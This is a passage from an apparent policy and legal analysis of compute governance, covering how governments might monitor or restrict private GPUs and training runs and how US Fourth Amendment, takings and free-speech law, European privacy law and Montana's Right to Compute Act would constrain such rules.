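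A government could also regulate whoever organizes a shared training run. In the volunteer run Pluralis-8B, a single service, the Authorizer, decided which machines could join, checked that they ran unmodified software and assigned each one a stage. Contributors had accounts, and their machines regularly sent Pluralis readings such as GPU use. A public dashboard showed the run's progress and the machines' locations. As the organizer, Pluralis could therefore have reported the total FLOP, the data and the type of model without the government contacting any volunteers.

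Under this approach, a volunteer would need to know only whether the project had permission. The law could require organizers to report totals without naming anyone, because a list of participants would amount to a register of private owners. The approach is weakest when a project has no identifiable organizer or is based in a country that doesn't cooperate. The Covenant-72B project coordinated its participants through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls, although a known company designed the training run and published the results.

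### Leaving a floor and preparing for misuse

Governments could instead leave all hardware below a fixed threshold unmonitored, even as home computers became more capable, and prepare for what people might do with them. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences, and software developers could use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. Private owners would face no new limits on their hardware, though they might face more checks elsewhere, such as when ordering laboratory supplies.

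The rate of progress gives some idea of how much time there is to build defences. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP today. A top gaming card can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a year, which is 10,000 times less. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls threefold each year, it would take a little over eight years before the card could train one in a year. It would take four years if the compute needed fell tenfold each year, and about three if it fell 20-fold. Volunteers who pooled their machines would reach that point sooner, and Epoch AI expects that shared projects could produce larger open models that trail the frontier.

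These estimates all assume that the person at home has to train the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough memory can run the model the same day. The time available for building defences then depends mainly on what a few companies decide to release, and hardly at all on how many graphics cards people own. A government that left home computers alone would therefore have a strong reason to pay attention to those releases.

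Scher and colleagues mention strengthening defenders as one alternative to their treaty, but reject it because they don't think anyone could defend against a superintelligence with goals of its own. They are less pessimistic about the misuse of AI, and write that humanity could probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from it, including new biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. If home computers can contribute to misuse but can't produce a superintelligence, the case for a permanent floor is stronger than their overall position suggests.

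Nobody knows for certain where that point lies. One commenter on MIRI's post thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough to build a superintelligence. An H100 could do that much computation in 27 hours, and a top gaming card in three or four days. If 10^20 FLOP is enough, no floor would be safe, but no government could enforce a limit that low. The commenter concluded that any plan should avoid having to enforce such a limit.

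## When monitoring a private computer counts as a search

A government can reverse a policy of not monitoring home computers, but constitutional limits are harder to remove. In the United States, the most important limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. No court is known to have ruled on compute monitoring, so the conclusions below about chips, firmware and training runs are inferences from cases about apartments, junkyards, hotels, electricity meters and phones. Federal AI policy offers little guidance. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out that the Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 never mentions the amendment.

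### The Fourth Amendment test

A court first asks whether the government carried out a search, and then whether the search was reasonable. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it, so it does not apply to a company that collects data for its own purposes.

Officials conduct a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, as police did in *United States v. Jones* (2012) by attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car. Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged phone booth, they also conduct a search when they intrude on something a person tries to keep private, if society accepts that person's expectation of privacy as reasonable.

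Police looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant. A judge or magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the evidence is in the place police want to search, and the warrant must describe what they may look for. Police can act without a warrant in an emergency. Inspections for other purposes, such as fire safety, follow looser rules.

The table shows how courts would probably treat the main kinds of compute monitoring.

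| Act | Is it a search? | What officials would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a datacenter | Yes | An administrative warrant or a subpoena, unless the industry is "closely regulated" |
| Inspecting a home machine | Yes | A warrant |
| Collecting telemetry from a home machine | Yes | A warrant, unless the purpose is unrelated to law enforcement |
| Demanding a shop's sales records | Not of the buyer | A subpoena that the shop can challenge |
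| Demanding a cloud company's billing records | Probably not of the customer | A subpoena that the company can challenge |
| Demanding a cloud customer's files | Yes | A warrant |

### Inspecting a datacenter

The law on inspections starts with *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). A San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court sided with the tenant but let judges approve inspections of a whole area because of the age of its buildings or the time since the last inspection, without evidence against any particular home. In a companion case, *See v. Seattle*, the Court gave business premises similar protection.

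Hotel operators brought the most important recent case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because operators had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The burden on police under the ruling is light. They can issue an administrative subpoena, a written order for the records, without probable cause, and a review takes place only if the operator objects.

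Shavit's datacenter inspections could meet this standard if operators could object without being punished. Shavit would instead treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Inspectors would lose little by waiting for a review, because the chip keeps its log in memory that the owner can't alter. If they feared the owner would move the chips in the meantime, they could ask for authority to seal the racks.

In a closely regulated industry, inspectors may not need a warrant or a prior review at all. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars. The U.S. Supreme Court held that owners in such industries have a weaker expectation of privacy in their business premises. A warrantless inspection is reasonable there if it meets three conditions:

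- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation needs warrantless inspections to work.
- The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

AI datacenters probably don't qualify as a closely regulated industry today. By the time of *Patel*, the Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels because running one doesn't inherently pose a clear and significant risk to the public, and because most of the rules hotels follow also apply to many other businesses. The same is largely true of datacenters. The state laws on frontier AI regulate developers, and most datacenter work has nothing to do with training. Little argues in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the decision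 narrowed the whole exception.

Congress could strengthen the case by licensing large AI clusters and setting detailed rules for them. The government would then argue that frontier training is inherently dangerous, as mining is. It wouldn't necessarily matter that the industry is new, since the U.S. Supreme Court accepted car dismantling as a new branch of the much older junk trade. But AI datacenters most obviously developed from ordinary computer centers, which have no comparable history of inspection. The argument would be strongest for a site built mainly to train frontier models and weakest for a university cluster that happens to exceed sixteen H100s.

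State constitutions can give owners more protection. In 1992, New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state's constitution, though that ruling wouldn't stop federal inspectors.

### Inspecting a machine at home

The warrant exception for closely regulated industries covers commercial property, so it wouldn't let an inspector into a hobbyist's home. Privacy protection is strongest in the home, and the personal information on a computer is a further reason for protection. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone because of the amount of personal information on it, and a desktop computer can easily hold more.

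Reading only hashes from a graphics card would still be a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court refused to make protection depend on how much officials learn, giving the example of an officer who barely opens the front door and sees only a rug. Shipping the computer to a neutral site would keep the inspector out of the house, but taking the computer would be a seizure and examining it would still be a search.

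It is less clear what kind of warrant the inspector would need. Under the reasoning in *Camara*, a judge might approve random inspections of registered GPUs without any evidence against their owners, since random selection is at least neutral. Such a warrant would prevent an inspector from singling out an owner over a grudge, though any owner of a registered GPU could still be inspected.

The Court accepted area warrants partly because housing inspections had a long history, were not personal and did not aim to find evidence of crime. Searching a computer for illegal training is new, highly personal and meant to find a violation. Courts should therefore require evidence about the particular owner. If the penalties are civil, however, a government could argue that the inspection is only regulatory.

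The United States has dealt with a similar problem in arms control. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required warrants for inspections when the subject refused consent. Without consent, routine inspections of declared sites need an administrative warrant. Challenge inspections, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would probably need similar terms, because a treaty can't override the Fourth Amendment.

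### Collecting readings from a home computer

Telemetry lets the authority stay outside the house, but the agents in *Kyllo* also stayed outside. They pointed a thermal imager at a home and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court held that this was a search because the imager was not in general public use and revealed details of the home that officials could otherwise have learned only by going in. Readings from a graphics card also come from inside the home, and they can reveal far more than the imager did.

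Many gamers use GPU monitoring software to check their own cards' temperatures, but the public doesn't routinely use it to read strangers' cards. This distinction matters because the government might argue that such software is in general public use.

The closest case on continuous readings is the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. The city installed smart meters that recorded each home's power use every fifteen minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. Residents couldn't opt out. A group of residents argued that the readings showed when people were home, when they slept and which appliances they used.

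All three judges agreed that this was a search, in what the EFF called the first ruling of its kind. They also found the search reasonable without a warrant, because the city's interest in a modern grid outweighed the limited intrusion. The table compares the features they relied on with those of a scheme that collects telemetry from home GPUs.

| Feature | Naperville's meters | Detecting training on home GPUs |
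|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every 15 minutes | Every second, in Rahman and Tajdari's method |
| Entry into the home | None | None |
| Who collects the data | The city's utility | A manufacturer or a monitoring authority |
| Purpose | Running the grid | Finding unreported or forbidden training |
| Risk of prosecution | Very small | Real, if illegal training is a crime |
| Police access | Only with a warrant or court order | Whatever the law allows |
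| Public benefit | Cheaper power and faster repairs | Large for big clusters, doubtful for one gaming card |

The difference in purpose probably hurts the government's case most. The Seventh Circuit remarked that "using too much electricity is not yet a crime in Naperville", whereas a system for detecting illegal training exists to find violations. Readings every second are also 900 times as frequent as Naperville's, and the judges warned that shorter intervals or easier access for police or other officials could change their conclusion.

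A scheme would have a better chance of being upheld if it carried only civil penalties, took readings infrequently and barred the agency from sharing them with the police. But the ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

The government's best argument may be that a well-designed device could reveal nothing except lawbreaking. The Supreme Court has held that a chemical test showing only whether a powder is cocaine is not a search, and neither is a drug dog's sniff at a lawful traffic stop, because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband. A training classifier doesn't fit this rule, since most training is lawful and the classifier sometimes mistakes other work for training. A card that reported nothing until its owner had exceeded a legal limit would come closer to fitting it. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Court found a search when police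 took a drug dog to a front door, because they had intruded on private property. An owner could argue that compulsory monitoring firmware inside her computer is also an intrusion on her property.

She might have bought the card with the firmware already installed. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a container before the suspects received it. The transfer was not a search, but it was a search to use the beeper to learn that the container was inside a private house. By analogy, selling her the card would be lawful, but reading it while it is in her home would require justification. A location check that shows only that a chip is within 2,000 kilometres of a server reveals nothing about the inside of a house, so it may not be a search.

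If an authority needed a warrant to collect telemetry from a home, it would have to start with other evidence, such as a tip or a purchase of many cards. A single flag wouldn't show probable cause, and the authority would already need a warrant to collect the months of readings that could.

### Sales and cloud records

An authority could get some of that evidence from companies. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers people dial in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

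In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to location records from mobile phone networks. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's records without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they revealed so much and because people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further in June. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. The police then chose some phones for a closer look and got three names, including that of Okello Chatrie, who was charged with the robbery.

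Six justices agreed that this was a search. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. It noted that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on and warned some that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. It also compared location history to emails, documents and photos, which people reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

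The ruling probably won't help someone who buys a graphics card. A sales record shows one transaction, and the shop creates it in the ordinary course of business, like the bank records in *Miller*. The right to ask for a review of the demand belongs to the shop, not the buyer. A law could also require shops to report large sales, since in 1974 the Court upheld a rule that made banks report large cash transactions. The Fourth Amendment therefore offers little protection against a register of buyers, though it strongly protects the machines they take home.

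Cloud customers' files have stronger legal protection than their billing records. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, expects the third-party doctrine to apply to the amount of computing a customer buys and the provider's usage logs, but not to the customer's encrypted data. *Chatrie*, which came later, strengthens the conclusion about encrypted data but makes the one about purchases and logs less certain. A monthly total of GPU hours still looks like a billing record. A second-by-second record of a rented GPU's activity is much more revealing, although the government could argue that renting GPUs, unlike carrying a phone, is not a normal part of daily life.

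The doctrine should be even weaker for telemetry that a home computer has to send to its manufacturer. In Naperville, the Seventh Circuit wrote that "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". Clicking "accept" on the licence for a device driver might not make the sharing voluntary. Lu reports that some courts have held that users give up Fourth Amendment protection when they accept terms of service, while others have held that users keep it.

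If a manufacturer held such data, the authority might ask it to identify every card that had spent more than 500 hours in a month on training. Like a geofence warrant, this request would involve searching everyone's records to find a suspect. The eventual ruling on Chatrie's warrant may therefore matter more for compute monitoring than the Supreme Court's decision.

Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for a different reason. He regards the location data as Chatrie's "personal property", according to CyberScoop. If other judges adopted this view, the owner of a graphics card could claim the card's readings as her own papers or effects, wherever the manufacturer stored them.

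### When a manufacturer acts for the government

A government probably could not avoid these limits by legally requiring chip manufacturers to install monitoring firmware, because the manufacturers would likely count as acting for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that private railways acted for the government when they followed federal rules on testing workers for drugs. This applied even to tests that the rules allowed but did not require, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results.

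Monitoring that counts as a search could still be legal. The Court upheld warrantless tests of railway workers because they had safety-critical jobs in a heavily regulated industry. Operators of frontier datacenters might one day be comparable to those workers, but people who play games at home are not.

The answer is less clear when a company has its own reasons to look. Lu compares compute monitoring with the search for images of child abuse in online accounts. Federal law requires companies to report the images they find but doesn't require them to search. Several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily aren't government agents. Lu concludes that a cloud company could likewise report a dangerous training run it already knew about without becoming a government agent, but that a duty to inspect customers' data could make it one.

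Nvidia could say that it monitors gaming cards to enforce its ban on datacenter use. If a court accepted that, Nvidia could share its findings, and the government could use them without a warrant as long as it learned nothing more than Nvidia already had. Courts disagree about how this rule applies when software flags a file and no employee looks at it. The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees* reports that an appeals court deepened the split in March 2026. Software that flags AI training would raise the same problem, because officials who opened the owner's files to check a flag would learn much more than they had from the flag itself.

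A firmware limit that reports nothing, such as a cap on linking chips enforced entirely inside the hardware, probably isn't a search, because it gives the government no information. An owner who objected would have to rely on other rights.

### European law

The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't protect foreigners' property abroad. A hobbyist in Munich whose H100 appeared in an American register would have to rely on European law, which protects personal data more broadly.

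Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life, home and correspondence. It binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. A government may interfere with these rights only if a clear law allows it, the aim is legitimate, such as national security, and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. Judges don't first have to decide whether something was a search, and information doesn't lose its protection when someone gives it to a company. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that merely storing someone's DNA profile interfered with private life, and that indefinitely keeping the profiles of people without convictions was disproportionate.

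Two later cases suggest how the court might treat compute monitoring. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it allowed a law that made phone companies record the identity of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. It might also allow a basic register of GPU buyers, since that too would contain little more than names and addresses. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it ruled against a duty to help the authorities decrypt messages, partly because this would weaken security for every user. Owners could use that reasoning against firmware that gave officials access to every graphics card.

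The EU's court has been strict about collecting data on everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that even fighting serious crime doesn't justify general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data. It later allowed governments to order such retention for a limited time, subject to independent review, when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. It has also been more lenient about retaining IP addresses and basic identity data.

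These rulings concern communications data, so they don't directly settle how the law treats GPU readings. By analogy, permanently collecting telemetry from every home GPU would probably be unlawful, but monitoring particular suspects could be lawful. A government might invoke the national security exception, but it would need to show an actual threat and couldn't keep renewing the order merely because AI might become dangerous.

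EU data-protection law would also apply. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), readings linked to an identifiable owner are personal data. Whoever collects them needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than that purpose requires. A law can supply the legal basis, but it must be proportionate. The separate ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before anyone reads information from a user's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary to provide a service the user asked for. A manufacturer would therefore usually need consent to collect optional telemetry from a home computer. Police work falls under separate rules, and national security is largely outside EU data-protection law.

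In 2008, Germany's Constitutional Court recognized a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, a right that fits personal computers particularly well. The court held that the state may secretly enter someone's computer only when there are concrete signs of danger to something as important as life or liberty, and in principle only with a judge's approval. Compulsory monitoring firmware wouldn't be secret if the law announced it, but it would still threaten the integrity of the owner's machine.

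### Safeguards that follow from the cases

A monitoring law could require officials to get a warrant, based on evidence about the particular owner, before inspecting a home computer or its readings. This would rule out area warrants and random inspections of home GPUs. It would also prevent officials from treating a single flag for possible AI training as sufficient evidence.

A judge should approve each step that exposes more about a person. Justice Jackson's separate opinion in *Chatrie* shows why. The warrant didn't stop the police from first asking for further data on all 19 phones that Google had found, and they reduced the list only because Google insisted. Under a telemetry scheme, officials might start with anonymous totals, but they should need a judge's permission to learn an owner's name and again to examine her files.

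Limits on how the data can be used are just as important. Naperville's utility couldn't give customer data to the police without a warrant or court order, which helped the city win. A monitoring agency could follow a similar rule, and the law could bar it from using the data to investigate tax, copyright or other unrelated offences. The law could also bar manufacturers from using compulsory readings to enforce their own licence terms.

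American courts have said less about how long officials may keep data, and the judges in *Naperville* accepted three years, so a legislature would have to set any shorter limit. It could also keep the data out of central databases. Google began storing location history on users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Similarly, if a graphics card kept only a running total of training time and stored it on the owner's machine, the manufacturer would have no data to hand over.

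Businesses and universities need a chance to object before they comply. Inspectors could state in writing which chips or records they want and give the operator a few days to ask for a review, with no penalty in the meantime. This matters most for a university department or small company that has just crossed a hardware threshold and has no lawyers experienced with inspections.

Owners also need remedies outside the criminal courts. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but allowed the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. An owner whose computer is searched unlawfully may also never be tried, in which case excluding evidence would not help her. The law could require officials to notify her afterwards, show her the readings they used, correct any mistaken flag and pay for any damage to the machine.

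## Property, expression and right-to-compute laws

A warrant requirement limits what officials can learn about a computer, but it does little for an owner if the government takes the machine, moves it or forbids some uses of it without looking inside. She would have to rely on her rights to property and free speech, or on a right-to-compute law if her state has one. No court is known to have applied any of these to rules on AI training, so the likely answers have to be inferred from cases about raisins, eagle feathers, cable boxes and encryption.

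### Taking chips or moving them

The Takings Clause requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this covers personal belongings as well as land. Federal rules required raisin growers to give up part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, to keep prices high. The Court found a taking even though the growers kept a claim to any profit the government made on those raisins.

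Rules that only restrict how owners use their property are usually not takings. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the cost to the owners, how far the rule disrupts their investment plans, and the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under this test.

MIRI's draft treaty would make the owners of clusters above its limit move their chips to a monitored site. An owner would keep title and could still use her chips over a network, whereas the raisin growers in *Horne* lost the use of their raisins. But she would lose possession of the chips and the power to keep other people away from them. If the government chose the site and controlled access to it, she would have a good claim for compensation under *Horne*. Her claim would be weaker if she could choose among private datacenters and remove the chips once she had sold enough to fall below the limit.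 Governments already tell owners where to store explosives without compensating them.

Scher and colleagues suggest another route for consolidating chips, which is eminent domain, the government's power to buy property from an unwilling owner. Just compensation normally means the market value on the day of the taking. Suppose a hobbyist bought seventeen used A100s at $7,000 each, or $119,000 in all, and the price has since fallen to $4,000. She would receive:

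17 × $4,000 = $68,000

If renting an A100 costs a dollar an hour, that money would rent seventeen of them for 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months of continuous use. She would get nothing for the work of building the cluster, or for losing a place to process data she didn't want on anyone else's premises.

The clause also rarely stops a taking, because courts generally won't block one if the owner can sue for payment afterwards (*Knick v. Township of Scott*, 2019). Such a lawsuit is worth bringing for a company with thousands of chips, but someone who lost a single $1,500 graphics card would spend more than that on a lawyer unless many owners sued together.

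### Use bans, firmware and inspection rooms

A ban on large training runs would leave the chips with their owners. The closest precedent is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which Congress had banned the sale of eagle-feather artefacts that traders had already lawfully acquired. The Supreme Court found no taking, because the traders could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. The owner of a chip cluster would have a weaker claim than the traders, because she could still rent the cluster out for film rendering or climate modelling.

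Even a ban on possession might not require the government to compensate owners. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a Maryland ban on devices that make guns fire faster. The court found no taking because the state hadn't claimed the devices for itself or given them to anyone else. Graphics cards are much less obviously dangerous than gun accessories, but a government that considered them dangerous enough to ban would cite this case.

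Mandatory firmware raises a different problem because it puts something the owner doesn't want inside a machine she keeps. *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982) concerned a New York law that required landlords to let a cable company attach wires and two small boxes to their buildings. The Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, however little space it uses. An owner could argue that monitoring firmware permanently occupies part of her computer's memory.

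The argument is clever but would probably fail. The Court added in *Loretto* that states could still make landlords install smoke detectors and mailboxes, since no outsider would be occupying the building. Monitoring firmware is part of the owner's own card, as a smoke detector is part of the landlord's building, but an outsider decides what it does. Even if the owner won, she might receive very little, since New York's cable commission had set the usual payment to landlords at one dollar. Someone who bought a new card with the firmware already installed would have no claim, because she never owned an unrestricted one.

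*Loretto* fits the sealed verification room in Cankaya's design much better, because the room would take up floor space in a datacenter and the operator couldn't freely enter or remove it. Visits by inspectors are less of a problem because of exceptions the Court made in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). The Court held that California took property when it let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, but it exempted lawful searches and inspections that are a reasonable condition of a permit. A government that licensed large datacenters could therefore require visits, and perhaps the room as well, without paying. Such a condition would be harder to defend for a gaming card, because nobody needs a permit to own one.

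European owners have a broader but more flexible right. Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees people and companies the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions. It binds every member of the Council of Europe except Switzerland and Monaco, which have not ratified the protocol. The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes between depriving people of property and controlling how they use it. A government that takes someone's property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. It can often control use without paying if it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner.

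Britain's 1997 handgun ban gives some idea of how this might work for chips. The government paid owners for the guns they surrendered, but not dealers for their lost future business, and in 2000 the court rejected a dealer's complaint. By analogy, a European government that bought up private clusters would owe something close to their market value, but perhaps nothing to a small firm that had rented them out for a living. Forced relocation would probably count as control of use. A hobbyist could still argue that a rule designed for datacenters put too heavy a burden on her personally, which is easier to argue under the fair-balance test than under the Takings Clause.

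### Training as speech

The argument that AI training is speech starts with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program that the State Department classified as a weapon, so he needed a licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, is a means of expression. It struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication. The ruling is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before it could do so.

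Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government can regulate this function under a more lenient test than it would face for banning a book.

Publishing a training program is therefore probably protected. A developer could argue that training itself is protected too, because a model's weights contain information drawn from its training data, and the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). A right to publish a model would also be of little use if the government could forbid anyone to make one. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a special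 tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, and a developer might compare the computing power used for AI to that paper and ink.

The free-speech argument is weakest when it moves from writing code to running it. Publishing code tells other programmers something, but running it on a graphics card for a month may not communicate anything. Courts haven't even settled whether a finished model's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

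A government would add that a limit on FLOP has nothing to do with what a model expresses, since it would apply equally to a model trained on sermons and one trained on chess games. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park because the city was concerned with noise, not the content of the songs. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a ban on destroying draft cards, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. A limit on very large training runs could well pass that test.

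High thresholds can also be a legal weakness, though. Minnesota exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink a newspaper used each year, so only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation papers had to pay the tax in 1974. The Court considered this a second defect because the tax singled out a few large publishers. An AI threshold that spares every hobbyist also singles out a few large developers. The government would answer that larger training runs carry more risk, whereas a newspaper doesn't become more dangerous to the public when it uses more ink.

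Other rules would be harder to defend. President Biden's rescinded order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data than for other models, and a developer could call this discrimination by subject matter. If training is speech, requiring approval before each run would resemble the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would be the hardest to defend, because banning a researcher from publishing a more efficient training algorithm would restrict speech directly, whether or not courts treat training itself as speech. Among people working at home, those who write about training methods may therefore have the strongest First Amendment claim, whether or not they own a graphics card.

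### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (SB 212) became law in April 2025. In the act's findings, the legislature derives a "fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools" from the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution. In the preamble, it objects that governments increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions on private computing.

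The right takes up one sentence, which requires any government restriction on private ownership of "computational resources", or on their use for lawful purposes, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to restrictions on fundamental rights. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government needs evidence, not just a plausible worry.

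"Computational resources" covers almost anything that processes information, including hardware, software, algorithms, networks, platforms, cryptography and analog tools. The definition sets no minimum or maximum size, so a family laptop and a warehouse full of H100 GPUs have the same protection.

The phrase "for lawful purposes" could remove much of the act's protection. If Montana banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the state could argue that the act didn't protect such runs because they were no longer lawful. On that reading, the act wouldn't protect against any ban. A court would more sensibly ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the restriction under challenge, but the act doesn't specify this test.

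A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. The legislature gives four examples:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
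- preventing nuisances from datacenter buildings

The list does not include dangerous training runs, but it is open-ended, and stopping someone from developing a biological weapon would surely be an interest of the highest order.

The infrastructure provisions are the only part of the act that puts a duty on people who use AI, and they do not affect someone who trains a model at home. Anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A critical system is one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act never defines. The policy is due only after the system is in use, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. An earlier title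 of the bill called for "shutdown capabilities", which the final version dropped.

The act also contains no penalties and no complaint procedure, so an owner would presumably have to ask a court to declare a restriction invalid. Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) places the right in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property, which suggests it will be most useful against those actions. As an ordinary statute, the act can restrain agencies, counties and cities, but a later legislature can repeal or override it. An owner could then argue that the right comes from the state constitution, as the act's findings claim, but courts would not have to agree.

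### Two rules tested against the act

Suppose a Montana agency wanted a register of home GPUs. The act applies only to a government action that "restricts the common or intended use" of computing resources by their owner or guests. If shops reported their sales and owners didn't have to do anything, the register wouldn't restrict anyone's use, and the act probably wouldn't apply. If the agency made it illegal to use an unregistered card, the act almost certainly would apply, because its definition of government actions includes conditions and permits. It is less clear whether the act would apply to a rule that fined owners for failing to register but let them keep using their cards.

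Once the act applied, the agency would have trouble defending the register. It would have to show that listing thousands of gaming cards was necessary, even though a single card would have to run continuously for about a year to reach even MIRI's reporting threshold. A register of large clusters would be an obvious and less restrictive alternative.

Now suppose the agency required every datacenter with more than 1,600 H100-equivalents to install Shavit's logging firmware. The act would apply because the firmware restricts use of the chips, briefly freezing them and preventing operators from running their own versions of the firmware. The agency would have a much stronger case here. At half its rated speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four years using 16-bit numbers, or two years using 8-bit numbers. The rule would also leave small owners alone, and inspectors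 would see hashes instead of private data.

The operator would reply that California relies on self-reporting, which is less restrictive. The agency could answer that self-reporting misses the runs that a dishonest developer conceals. The agency would find it harder to prove that the rule was "demonstrably necessary", since the catastrophe it was meant to prevent had not happened, and a developer could avoid the rule by building across the border in Idaho. Either side could win. The act probably wouldn't apply if the agency only asked the electricity company for the building's meter readings, because that wouldn't restrict the use of the chips.

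The act therefore protects owners better from bans and permit requirements than from monitoring, and it does not mention privacy. Montana's constitution separately requires a compelling state interest for any infringement of individual privacy, so a resident whose graphics card had to send readings to the state might do better to rely on the constitution.

### Bills in other states

MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, was following 986 AI bills across all 50 states when it reported on SB 212 in *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Several states have since considered laws similar to SB 212. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses, has published the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill with the same test.

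New Hampshire first considered a constitutional amendment, CACR 6. According to its title in the New Hampshire General Court's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025), the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Unlike Montana's act, the amendment would have bound later legislatures, but it needed approval from three-fifths of both chambers and two-thirds of the voters. A House committee recommended against it 17–0, and the House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026.

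On the same day, the House took up an ordinary bill, HB 1124, the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026). It follows Montana's strict test for restrictions on computing, but it would also forbid the state to "otherwise infringe upon a person's rights to property, free expression, or privacy" in connection with computing unless the state met the same test. An owner could therefore challenge a register or a telemetry rule even if she could still use her computer as before.

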